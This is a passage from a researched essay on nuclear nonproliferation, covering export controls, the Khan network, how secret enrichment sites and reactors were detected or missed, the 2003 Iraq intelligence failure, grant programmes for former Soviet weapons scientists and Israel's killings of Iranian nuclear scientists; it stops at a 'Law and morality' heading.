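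Single refusals are easier to trace. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that in 1954 the occupation authorities in West Germany stopped a firm from selling centrifuges to Brazil. Brazil got machines of this kind a few years later, but they were too weak to be of much use. In April 2003 German authorities stopped a ship carrying aluminium tubes, apparently for centrifuge casings, to North Korea. North Korea had its centrifuge plant by 2010, so the seizure delayed it by seven years at most.

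Cost was a weaker obstacle. Khan could charge what he liked, and when the CIA told the Libyans it thought they had paid him $100 million, they answered that they had thought the price was $200 million. Libya, an oil state, could afford either sum. Some of Khan's goods were so poor that he had to send replacements, which also delayed Libya.

The purchases did make the programmes visible, which is the strongest part of the defenders' case. Because Libya had to order so much abroad, there were brokers for the CIA to recruit and a ship to stop. The commission credits the penetration of the network with most of what Washington knew about Libya's nuclear work. It also found that analysts had too readily treated buying parts as proof that Libya could use them. In 2001 they moved their estimate of when Libya could have a bomb from 2015 to 2007, a date that proved unrealistic.

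Kemp's argument is most troubling for export records, because a state that makes everything at home leaves no foreign orders to find. Controls strict enough to end smuggling might therefore also remove the best warning. So far, the states that most worried other governments have kept buying abroad. RUSI notes that both Iran and North Korea relied heavily on illicit imports for their later centrifuge work. They may have been able to manage without these imports and simply found buying easier, but as long as they buy, others can watch their purchases.

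### Recent cases and the suppliers' group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group turned fifty in 2025, under a South African chair. Its members reaffirmed the guidelines and control lists, held a seminar with African states that apply the guidelines or are considering them, and later updated the document that explains the group to outsiders (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). These are modest changes for a group that includes the United States, Russia and China, which disagree about more basic matters. Russia and China, for instance, say that the restored UN sanctions, which restrict nuclear sales to Iran, have no legal force.

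American prosecutors obtained guilty pleas in two very different cases in 2025. In January Takeshi Ebisawa, whom they described as a leader in Japanese organised crime, admitted trafficking nuclear material from Myanmar, including some weapons-grade plutonium. He was caught in a sting after offering the material to an undercover drugs agent, believing that it would go to Iran. No licensing office would have seen that offer. In July the software company Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university. Washington had restricted sales to the university in 2015 over suspected work on simulating nuclear explosions, but Cadence staff kept supplying it under another name until 2021. Company records helped prove the case years after the tools had arrived.

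### Whom the records cover

Licence files list the exporters, buyers and declared users, along with the goods, their value and their stated purpose. Customs offices hold shipping papers, and investigators can ask companies and banks for invoices and payment records. These records cover businesses and the people who run them. The CIA's work against Khan was also narrow, and Lawler recalls that no more than ten officers at headquarters worked on it full time. But it was intrusive for the people it reached. A Swiss parliamentary commission described plans to prosecute six CIA officers for illegally recruiting the Tinners and searching their homes and offices.

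These records leave out almost everyone else, including some people who matter to nonproliferation, such as a manufacturer who sells only to his own government, or a buyer whose goods fall just below the listed standard and who arouses no suspicion. The guidelines cover technical data as well as goods, but an e-mailed drawing doesn't go through customs. The IAEA found that much of the Khan network's sensitive information was in electronic form, including material on weapon design, and called this a matter of serious concern. Officials could ship Libya's centrifuges to the United States, but they couldn't know how many copies of the drawings remained.

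## What intelligence and open-source analysis found and missed

Inspectors have usually needed outside information to find undeclared nuclear plants. The IAEA depends partly on tips that national intelligence agencies volunteer, as Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The secret sites that are now publicly known were typically discovered two or three years after construction began. Intelligence agencies also overlooked warnings they already had, and before the 2003 invasion they described an Iraqi nuclear programme that did not exist.

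### How long the secrets lasted

The table dates each case from the start of building or final preparations, as far as the public record allows.

| Site or event | Work began | Outsiders detected it | Method | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet test | 29 August 1949 (the test) | 3 September 1949 | Filters on an American aircraft | 5 days after the test |
| Dimona, Israel | Early 1958 | July to December 1960 | Conversations, then photographs | 2½ to 3 years |
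| Kalahari test site, South Africa | By 1976 | July 1977 | Soviet satellite, perhaps also a spy | About 1 year or more |
| India's 1998 tests | April 1998 (final preparations) | 11 May 1998 | India's announcement and seismographs | No warning |
| Natanz, Iran | 2001 | August 2002, in public | Iranian exile group | 1 to 2 years |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | Photographs from inside, with satellite images | About 6 years |
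| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | By September 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | At most 3 years |
| Iraq before the 2003 war | No active programme | "Detected" in 2002 | Misread purchases and forged papers | False alarm |

The median delay for the five building projects is a little under three years. It falls to two years if Fordow began in 2007, as Iran says, rather than in 2006, as satellite images suggest. This calculation excludes the two tests because the date of an explosion does not show how long the earlier work stayed hidden.

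Outsiders found Dimona, Natanz, al-Kibar and Fordow before any of them had produced material for a weapon, so there was still time to act even when detection took several years. But a facility may be built late in a programme. Iran had worked secretly on centrifuges for more than 15 years before the exile group's announcement, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

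The median understates the problem because the table leaves out sites that nobody has found. If another five sites had stayed hidden for more than six years, the median for all ten would be above six. Baker's finding that the IAEA's strongest inspection system has no known major failures has the same weakness. A smaller error pushes the median up, because agencies may have known about Natanz or Fordow well before anyone said so in public.

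### Warnings already in the files

In 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. It was the 112th alert from a new detection system, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. Intelligence analysts did much worse than the detection system. Burr shows that three days before President Truman announced the test, they still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. CIA agents had gathered details of calcium production in East Germany for the Soviet uranium industry, but the analysts had not taken them into account.

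Dimona is a worse case because the clues arrived over more than two years. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces the first known American report of the site to July 1960, when an official of an American company passed on what an Israeli oil executive had told him. In September, after the American ambassador had noticed the building site from a helicopter, an Israeli official told him it was a textile plant. Later photographs plainly showed a reactor dome. In November Henry Gomberg, an American nuclear engineer visiting as a consultant, worked out from his conversations that Israel had a large secret project.

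A review ordered by the US intelligence board found that some agencies had held relevant information since April 1958. According to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, analysts had dismissed a report about the site in mid-1959 because other parts of the report were false. Cohen and Burr think the project might not have survived if it had been discovered a year or two earlier. That is plausible, because Israel still depended on France for the reactor and on Norway for heavy water, and the United States could have pressed both countries.

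A Soviet satellite photographed South Africa's test site in early July 1977. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African officer who spied for Moscow, later claimed to have tipped off the Soviets, according to Arms Control Wonk (2015), a blog by arms control specialists. In August the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter asking for "energetic efforts" to stop South Africa, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He also wrote to the British prime minister. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* says the Americans seem to have had similar pictures already. South Africa abandoned the planned test under the pressure that followed.

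India learned from an earlier American success how to hide its 1998 nuclear test preparations. In 1995 American satellites had spotted preparations at Pokhran, and the US ambassador showed Indian officials a picture while urging them to stop. In 1998 Indian engineers did much of the work at night and returned equipment to its usual place by morning. American analysts were not watching the site closely because they doubted that the new government would test so soon, even though its election manifesto had promised nuclear weapons.

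### What satellite images show

Satellites are best at finding activities that need large structures or give off heat. They can detect uranium mines and mills, as well as drilling rigs, shafts and cables at test sites. A reactor making enough plutonium for ten weapons a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, according to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005). Infrared sensors could detect that heat.

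The same study called it unlikely that a state could hide the reactor itself, but Syria was doing so at the time. It put a plain, box-shaped building around its reactor at al-Kibar, and the reactor gave off no detectable heat because it had not started operating. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was until they saw photographs taken inside.

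Reprocessing plants release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is hard to trap. The National Academies cite an IAEA study that estimated samplers could detect a small plant from more than 100 kilometres away in stable weather. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, is less optimistic about small plants because decades of reprocessing have left so much krypton-85 in the air.

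Experts can also disagree about a clear signal. In September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a flash over the South Atlantic. A CIA-sponsored panel thought it was probably a nuclear test, but a White House panel thought it probably was not (National Security Archive, 2016), and the dispute continues.

### Private analysts

Commercial companies began selling detailed satellite images around 2000. Private analysts compare images from different dates, measure buildings, and match features on the ground with photographs or official films. They are very good at finding large construction projects. In 2021, two groups found more than 200 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* now describes large-scale silo building as nearly impossible to hide.

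Natanz was an early success. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, named the site at a press conference in Washington. Some researchers suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave it the information. The Institute for Science and International Security, a small Washington research group, then obtained commercial satellite images and in December publicly identified the site as a probable centrifuge plant. The images showed large underground halls under construction, which were consistent with an enrichment plant, but no centrifuges. Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants.

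The exile group was much less convincing in 2015, when it claimed to have found another underground enrichment site, near Tehran, and showed a photograph of a heavy door. Private researchers traced the photograph to an Iranian company that sells safes. They argued that the site probably belonged to a firm making identity documents.

Kangson, near Pyongyang, is harder to judge. In 2018 Ankit Panda and researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California identified a large hall at the site as a secret enrichment plant, starting from information that American intelligence had apparently gathered. They cited evidence such as snow melting early on the roof. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, argued in 2020 that the site looked more like a workshop for centrifuge parts. In 2024 North Korea published photographs of its leader walking among centrifuges, and the IAEA said they were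 consistent with the main building at Kangson. The site is therefore probably an enrichment plant, but no inspector has been inside.

In both the Natanz and Kangson cases, private analysts began with a tip. Satellite images are much better for checking a claim about a particular place than for searching a whole country for an ordinary-looking building.

### Why centrifuges are hard to see

Most large enrichment plants of the early Cold War used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers again and again. Each stage separates the two kinds of uranium only slightly. The smallest number of stages that could turn natural uranium into weapons-grade uranium is

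minimum stages = ln(R) ÷ ln(α)

Here R is the required increase in the ratio of uranium-235 to other uranium isotopes, about 1,260-fold for 90 per cent enrichment, and α is the increase from one stage. Wood and colleagues put α at no more than 1.004 for diffusion and at 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges. By this formula, diffusion needs at least 1,800 stages, and centrifuges need between 18 and 39. Real plants need more than the minimum, but the difference between the two methods explains why diffusion takes so many compressors and so much electricity.

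A diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor, according to Wood and colleagues, while a centrifuge plant uses about 160, similar to a catering business. The National Academies describe a centrifuge plant that could supply ten weapons a year with 10,000 machines, 10,000 square metres of floor and 300 kilowatts, or 30 watts per square metre. This is about a fifth of the other estimate, probably because the two sources assume different machines. By either estimate, the centrifuge plant would use no more power than many commercial buildings, while a diffusion plant with the same floor area would need about 100 megawatts.

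A smaller plant is even easier to hide. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp, who writes that a centrifuge plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the technologies because Oak Ridge produced far more uranium, but one bomb a year may be all a new nuclear state wants.

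Centrifuge plants are hard to find by air sampling. Most of their pipes operate below atmospheric pressure, so a leak usually draws air in and lets little gas out. Wood and colleagues think the gas that does escape cannot be detected more than a few kilometres away. *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (Kemp, 2008) proposes looking instead for the plants that turn uranium into gas for the centrifuges, because any gas that leaks there reacts with moisture to form a distinctive dust. In MIT News' *Explained*, Kemp imagines cheap, solar-powered sensors spread across a country like weather stations, with wind records used to trace the dust back to a few buildings.

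Nobody has deployed a network of environmental sensors to detect secret nuclear weapon programs. Kemp's review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), attributes this to cost, technical limits, uncertainty about the signals and simple countermeasures. Kemp concludes that long-term verification will have to rely on something other than environmental sensing. IAEA sampling can expose enrichment inside a suspect building, but someone has to identify the building first.

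### Iraq in 2003

After the 1991 war, inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than Western agencies had thought. American intelligence made the opposite mistake in October 2002. A National Intelligence Estimate said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a weapon within the decade, though the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed.

Much of the case that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme rested on high-strength aluminium tubes it had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but specialists at the Energy Department correctly judged that they suited artillery rockets. American and British leaders also claimed that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, but the documents describing a purchase from Niger proved to be forgeries. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei told the UN Security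 Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that its nuclear programme had ended in 1991. By the end of 2011 the war had killed nearly 4,500 American troops, and counts based mainly on press reports put violent deaths among Iraqi civilians at more than 100,000. The United States spent about $800 billion on the war. The intelligence error does not account for all the deaths and spending, because the nuclear claim was only one of several reasons for the war and some officials might have wanted to invade without it. But fear of an Iraqi bomb was an important part of the public case.

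The inspectors did better than the intelligence agencies because they could visit the suspect sites and examine the tubes. They could have corrected the mistake if Washington had been willing to wait. The error also made later warnings harder to act on. In 2007 American intelligence agencies were confident that Syria had built a reactor but much less confident that it had a weapons programme, and President George W. Bush declined to bomb the site.

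### A model of detection falling behind

New technology could make hiding easier faster than it improves detection. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model this as a race between two scores, one for a state's ability to hide a weapons programme and one for outsiders' ability to find it. Hiding starts at 20 and can rise to 120, helped by AI, 3D printing and better design software. Detection starts at 50 and rises in steps, because governments tend to improve it only after a crisis. The chance of catching a programme is

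0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + exp(0.4 × (hiding − detection)))

so it never falls below 10 per cent. States begin secret weapons programmes at a rate of one every twenty years. In one version of the model, the rate rises to as much as four times that as hiding gets easier. Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot", in which governments make three large improvements to detection within six years and sharpen its response to the gap between the scores.

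The table gives their estimates of the chance that at least one secret weapons programme escapes detection over ten years.

| Initial doubling time for hiding ability | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, attempts rise | Moonshot, attempts rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

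In the fastest case, better detection achieves little on its own, and Allison and Herzog suggest controlling the enabling technology or giving states less reason to want weapons. They describe their model as a way to organise thinking, not a forecast, and they chose many of its numbers because the values seemed plausible.

With the opening scores, the formula gives a secret programme only about one chance in 180,000 of escaping detection, which is hard to reconcile with Iran hiding its centrifuge work for 15 years. Allison and Herzog support their rate of attempts by counting programmes that outsiders have uncovered since 1991, which leaves out any still hidden. They also report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6 per cent.

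The speed of AI progress is also uncertain. Some measures of AI ability have recently doubled in less than seven months, but a model that writes better software does not necessarily make a factory harder to find. The argument that detection improves slowly and in response to crises is more convincing than the percentages.

### Named programmes and bulk collection

Intelligence agencies can start with a named person, company or site and collect information about it. They can also collect the messages or records of large numbers of people and search them later. This is called bulk collection, and it comes much closer to mass surveillance.

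The published nuclear findings mostly came from the first method, or from sensors that do not monitor people. In 1949, the aircraft sampled air over an ocean. Gomberg worked out what Israel was doing from conversations with its scientists, and the photographs of al-Kibar reportedly came from the computer of a senior Syrian nuclear official. American work on South Africa focused on particular institutions and plants, according to the National Security Archive. The National Academies likewise stress imports of special equipment and messages "between certain individuals". Kemp told MIT News in 2018 that the best information about Iran's programme came from traditional intelligence rather than inspections.

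Agencies closely guard their interception methods, so the public record probably understates how much interception contributed. The mid-1959 report on Dimona came from "special intelligence sources", a phrase that usually means intercepted communications. The CIA also learned about the early Soviet programme partly by opening mail, and Burr does not say how many people's letters it opened. An agency looking for one engineer's messages may have to tap a cable that also carries thousands of other people's messages.

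In 2014 President Barack Obama limited the use of communications collected in bulk to six purposes, one of which was countering the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The rule shows that officials wanted this option, but not that bulk collection ever exposed a nuclear site. The same year an official privacy board found no case in which the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. That programme was for terrorism cases, so the finding is only indirect evidence about nuclear ones.

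Another American programme, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, collects the messages of chosen foreigners abroad. Officials say it helps them track weapons proliferators, but they have published too little for outsiders to check how much it helps. The programme had nearly 250,000 targets in 2022, across all subjects, and it also collects messages from people who write to those targets. It is still selective, but far broader than watching a few dozen weapons scientists.

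Narrow methods have a good chance of detecting a state programme because it needs so many workers, any of whom might talk. South Africa's weapons programme employed about 1,000 people over its lifetime, and the National Academies estimate that even an experienced state would need several hundred for a completely secret one. Once a state or group has the fissile material, far fewer people need to know about it. An ordinary house could hold enough for hundreds of weapons, and the radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres, or less with shielding.

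## Programmes aimed at scientists, from grants to killings

Even a small weapons programme needs people with rare skills, so governments have vetted nuclear scientists and restricted what they may publish and where foreigners may study. Governments have also paid some scientists to take up other work, and Israel has killed some.

### Vetting, secrecy and interviews

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category of secret information called Restricted Data that covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of fissile material. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it counts as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb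 works. The writer had no clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

The law applies to everyone, but officials mostly watch the people they give the secrets to. Applicants for a clearance list their past addresses, relatives and foreign contacts, and investigators check records and question people who know them. The checks continue for as long as someone holds the clearance. Staff who handle weapons or fissile material also take psychological and drug tests.

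Vetting can be oppressive and still fail. The FBI followed J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, and tapped his telephone. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance in 1954, a decision the Energy Department annulled in 2022. British and American officials cleared the physicist Klaus Fuchs to work at Los Alamos, and he gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb.

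Visa screening covers people who have not yet learned any secrets. Since 1998 American consulates have sent applicants in sensitive fields for a security review known as Visas Mantis, and since 2007 Britain has required many foreign postgraduates to get clearance before studying certain subjects. These checks are meant to stop a country from acquiring expertise through its students, without hiring anyone. Parrish and Robinson (2000) observed that weapons knowledge was increasingly leaking from the former Soviet Union through the training of foreigners. In July 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Such rules can also put a whole nationality under suspicion. In 2008 the Netherlands barred Iranians from some technical courses and laboratories, and Dutch courts later struck the rule down as discriminatory.

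Governments have interviewed or eavesdropped on far fewer scientists. In 1945 Britain held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded their conversations for six months with hidden microphones. The recordings helped show how far Germany had been from a bomb. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqis in private and to take scientists and their families abroad. Iraq supplied about 500 names, but many scientists would not talk without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. They had good reason to fear their government, so their reluctance proved little about whether Iraq had a weapons programme.

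No government publishes a full count of the people it has monitored in these ways, but approximate figures exist for some groups.

| Group | Approximate number | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project workers, 1944 | 125,000 | Background checks, informants and, at Los Alamos, censored mail |
| German scientists at Farm Hall, 1945 | 10 | Hidden microphones |
| Iraqi weapons specialists named to inspectors, 2002 | 500 | Requests for interviews |
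| US visa applicants in sensitive fields, early 2000s | More than 10,000 a year | Review by several agencies |
| People with US Energy Department clearances, recent years | Around 100,000 | Repeated background checks |

The last group is about 3 in every 10,000 Americans. If the other nuclear-armed states vet a similar number of workers relative to the size of their programmes, the worldwide total is probably several hundred thousand. That is a lot of people, but a small fraction of those countries' populations, and most accepted the checks as a condition of the job.

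### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left many weapons scientists without a reliable salary. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, describes reports of nuclear physicists going on hunger strike and looking for work as tram operators. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself after his staff had gone more than five months without pay. Western governments feared that these scientists would sell their skills to Iran or North Korea.

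They responded by offering grants for civilian research. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) was based in Moscow, and its members included Russia and Western governments. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* dates it to 1992. A Ukrainian counterpart opened in Kyiv in 1995. Scientists proposed peaceful projects, member governments chose which to fund, and the centre paid the grants tax-free into the scientists' own bank accounts. By about 2010 the Moscow centre had, by its own count, committed more than $800 million to projects involving over 70,000 people. The Ukrainian centre had committed more than $200 million.

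The US Department of Energy started Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention in 1994. It paired Soviet-era institutes with American laboratories and companies, and hoped the grants would lead to permanent commercial jobs. The main public audit of the scheme is *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. By 2007 the department had spent $309 million on the scheme and claimed to have supported 16,770 scientists and created 2,790 long-term jobs. The department also ran a programme in Russia's closed nuclear cities from 1998 until 2006, when the agreement with Russia expired.

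### What the survey found

The best evidence that grants changed scientists' intentions comes from a survey reported in Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). Deborah Yarsike Ball worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber is a sociologist. An earlier conference paper on the survey, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, gives the sample as 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists.

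The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* summarises a December 2004 lecture in which Ball presented the results. The scientists worked at twenty institutes, and half had received Western grants. Twenty-one per cent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The share was 12 per cent among those with Western grants and 25 per cent among the rest. (Two equal groups at 12 and 25 per cent would average 18.5 per cent, not 21, but missing answers could explain the gap.) Russian grants made no such difference, according to the conference paper.

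Ball concluded that "the programs work". The comparison supports her, but scientists who won Western grants may already have had more foreign contacts and better prospects. Rejected applicants would make a fairer comparison group, but they were only 12 per cent of the sample, or about 70 people, and Ball's summary combined them with scientists who had never applied. The State Department also paid for the survey, as part of an evaluation of its own grants.

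Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy barred the researchers from its institutes, so they could not question the people at its nuclear weapons laboratories. Among the scientists they did reach, those with experience of weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing to go abroad than the others. Someone who would consider a job abroad might never take one, or might take one unrelated to weapons.

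Few Soviet weapons scientists seem to have gone abroad to work on weapons. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. But in 1992 Russian authorities stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* recounts how the former director of a Soviet biological weapons institute offered his services to the Chinese embassy that same year. In 2011 the IAEA reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives. Press reports identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked at a Soviet nuclear weapons centre. He denied having worked on weapons in Iran and said he specialised in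 making tiny diamonds with explosives.

The low number of known defectors is weak evidence that the grants worked, because patriotism, family ties and Russian travel restrictions also kept people at home. One expert can do a lot of damage, so a programme that halved the number willing to leave might still fail to prevent serious harm.

### Who was paid

GAO's auditors had complete payment records for 97 of the Energy Department's projects. Of the 6,453 people on them, 3,472, or 54 per cent, claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. This group received about $10.1 million, or 40 per cent, of the $25.1 million that the projects paid to individuals. They were paid roughly $2,900 each, compared with $5,000 for those who did claim weapons experience. The department's rules required at least 60 per cent of the people on each project to have Soviet-era weapons experience, and 58 of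 the 97 projects fell short.

GAO counted 972 participants who were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked for the Soviet Union. Officials at ten of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO consulted said the American money helped them to recruit and keep younger scientists. This could help a weapons institute survive, which was close to the opposite of the programme's purpose. Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental group, quoted Congressman John Dingell asking whether the scheme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of Russian weapons scientists. Officials at Livermore defended including young people on the grounds that older colleagues can pass on weapons expertise, but that argument would justify including almost anyone at an institute.

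The claims about jobs were also shaky, because the department relied on companies and institutes to report them honestly. One Russian institute had reported 350 jobs but told the auditors that it employed at most 160 people in the resulting businesses, mostly part-time. Of the 2,790 jobs claimed, 898 were part-time, so some of the scientists in them may also have kept working at their old institutes.

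GAO's figures also have limits, because the auditors did not choose the projects at random and relied on what participants declared about themselves. Russia refused to provide participants' CVs, and some American officials said participants were under orders not to discuss weapons work. Some of the 54 per cent may therefore have had weapons experience that they did not declare. The auditors replied that nothing had prevented the scientists on one disputed project from declaring such experience.

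The programme also had no clear end point. The department still based its targets on a 1991 estimate of 60,000 Soviet weapons experts who might be a risk, although it had accepted in 2006 that the number was nearer 35,000. A senior Russian official told GAO in 2007 that the programme was no longer relevant because Russia's economy was strong. The department disagreed that it needed to reassess the programme, and its officials said foreign governments might still recruit selected individuals. Russia later left the Moscow centre, which moved to Kazakhstan.

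The grants were probably most useful in the 1990s, when relatively small sums mattered to people whose employers were not paying them. But it is hard to tell how many of those people were ever likely to leave for a hostile state, and the department did not keep the records needed to find out.

### Smaller efforts in Iraq and Libya

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the country's centrifuge work, gave American officials documents and centrifuge parts he had buried in his garden twelve years earlier. Inspectors had spent most of the 1990s dismantling the nuclear programme without finding them. Destroying equipment had not removed the knowledge, so the United States tried to give Iraqi scientists other work. By May 2007 the Energy Department had spent about $2.7 million in Iraq and approved 29 projects, on subjects such as radon exposure and salt-tolerant wheat. Most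 had no commercial prospects, and the lack of security made longer projects impractical.

In Libya the department estimated that about 200 scientists had dangerous knowledge. By the same date it had spent $934,000, of which $910,000 went to its own laboratories in the United States and about $24,000, or $120 per scientist, went to Libya. The Libyan government had said it would keep paying its former weapons scientists, so the Americans concentrated on converting the nuclear research centre at Tajura to work on desalination. Nobody seems to have measured whether either effort affected what the scientists did next.

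### Killings attributed to Israel

Israel's first known campaign against weapons scientists targeted German engineers whom Egypt hired in the early 1960s to build rockets. Some were veterans of the Nazi V-2 programme, and Israelis feared that they would arm the missiles with radioactive or other unconventional warheads. Heinz Krug, who supplied the project from Munich, disappeared in September 1962. That November a letter bomb maimed a German scientist's secretary, and a parcel bomb killed five Egyptian workers. In 1963 Swiss police arrested two Israeli agents for threatening an engineer's daughter, and the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, soon resigned. West Germany then offered some of the engineers jobs at home, and within a few years most of the group had left Egypt. The threats frightened them, but they also had better jobs to go to, and Egypt's project was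 already short of money and had no working guidance system.

In Iran, attackers killed Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari in 2010, Darioush Rezaeinejad in 2011 and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan in 2012. Some lists add Ardeshir Hosseinpour, who died in 2007, but the cause of his death is uncertain. Israel did not claim the killings, though most outside experts hold it responsible. Fereydoun Abbasi survived an attack in 2010 and ran Iran's atomic energy organisation from 2011 to 2013, according to TRT World's *Who are the top Iranian military officials and nuclear scientists killed in Israel’s recent attacks?*

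Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the IAEA had long wanted to interview, died in an ambush outside Tehran in November 2020. He had founded SPND, a defence research organisation that Western governments accuse of preserving the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon. Israel is widely believed to have killed him, according to the CNN report *Before winding down the war* (Salem and Shalev, 2026).

In June 2025 Israel began killing scientists openly, as part of a twelve-day war. The dead included Abbasi and the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi. TRT World reported early in the war that the Israeli army claimed to have killed nine scientists and that Reuters had counted at least 14. According to All Israel News, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later said 12 senior scientists had been killed. *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*, a report in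 the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, cites The Telegraph's figure of more than 30. The sources may differ because some counted only leading figures and others counted researchers of any rank.

Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In an April statement published by the Center for Israel Education (2026), Netanyahu claimed that another eight scientists who had worked on making the weapon itself had been killed. In July he put the total for the two wars at 20, according to Federalna's *Netanyahu* (2026). No independent count for 2026 has confirmed his figure. Salem and Shalev identify three of the dead: SPND's chairman, its research chief Ali Fouladvand, and Mohammad Reza Kia, a young scientist known for little beyond a few papers and his years as a doctoral student. An Israeli security source told them that the targets included laboratory staff and "the ranks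 that could replace them".

### What the killings achieved

Killing a scientist delays a programme if nobody else can do the work. Hymans's research suggests that good managers are scarcer than good engineers, so losing a manager like Fakhrizadeh should matter more than losing several technicians. But American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its organised weapons programme in 2003, so by 2020 there was little visible progress for his death to interrupt. SPND also continued after his death, and still had a chairman and a research chief when Israel killed them in 2026.

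Iran has planned for such losses. According to Avaz, Israeli experts say that every key Iranian scientist has at least one deputy and that they work in groups of two or three. Israel reportedly had a list of about 100 scientists, so even the highest count of those killed in 2025 would have left most of them alive. The programme also draws on universities, which can train successors, and this is probably why Israel has bombed university departments as well.

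The killings might have more effect by frightening the surviving scientists than by removing those killed. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman has reported that some Iranian scientists asked to move to civilian work after the earlier killings, though his account draws heavily on Israeli officials. An Iranian official told The Telegraph that after June 2025 most of the surviving scientists moved into guarded houses and those who taught at universities gave up their posts. These conditions must slow their work, and teaching probably suffers. Suspicion of spying also does damage. In August 2025 Iran hanged Ruzbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist it accused of helping Israel find his colleagues.

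Fear has not clearly changed Iran's policy. Iran more than doubled its number of installed centrifuges between early 2010 and 2013, during and just after the first series of killings. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death, parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent and threatening to restrict inspections. Members were already considering the measure before he died, so the killing probably hastened the law without being its only cause. Danny Citrinowicz, a former Iran specialist in Israeli military intelligence, said the surviving scientists had seen what happened to their colleagues and were no less determined to support the government.

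Netanyahu said in July 2026 that the two wars had set Iran back several years. Nicole Grajewski, a nuclear specialist at Sciences Po in Paris, told CNN in April that Iran could in theory build a weapon within one to two years of the fighting ending, using the uranium and knowledge it still had. Neither estimate separates the loss of scientists from the damage to Iran's facilities. The killings have probably caused delay, especially since 2025, but there is little evidence that they would stop a government that had decided to build a bomb.

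### Law and morality

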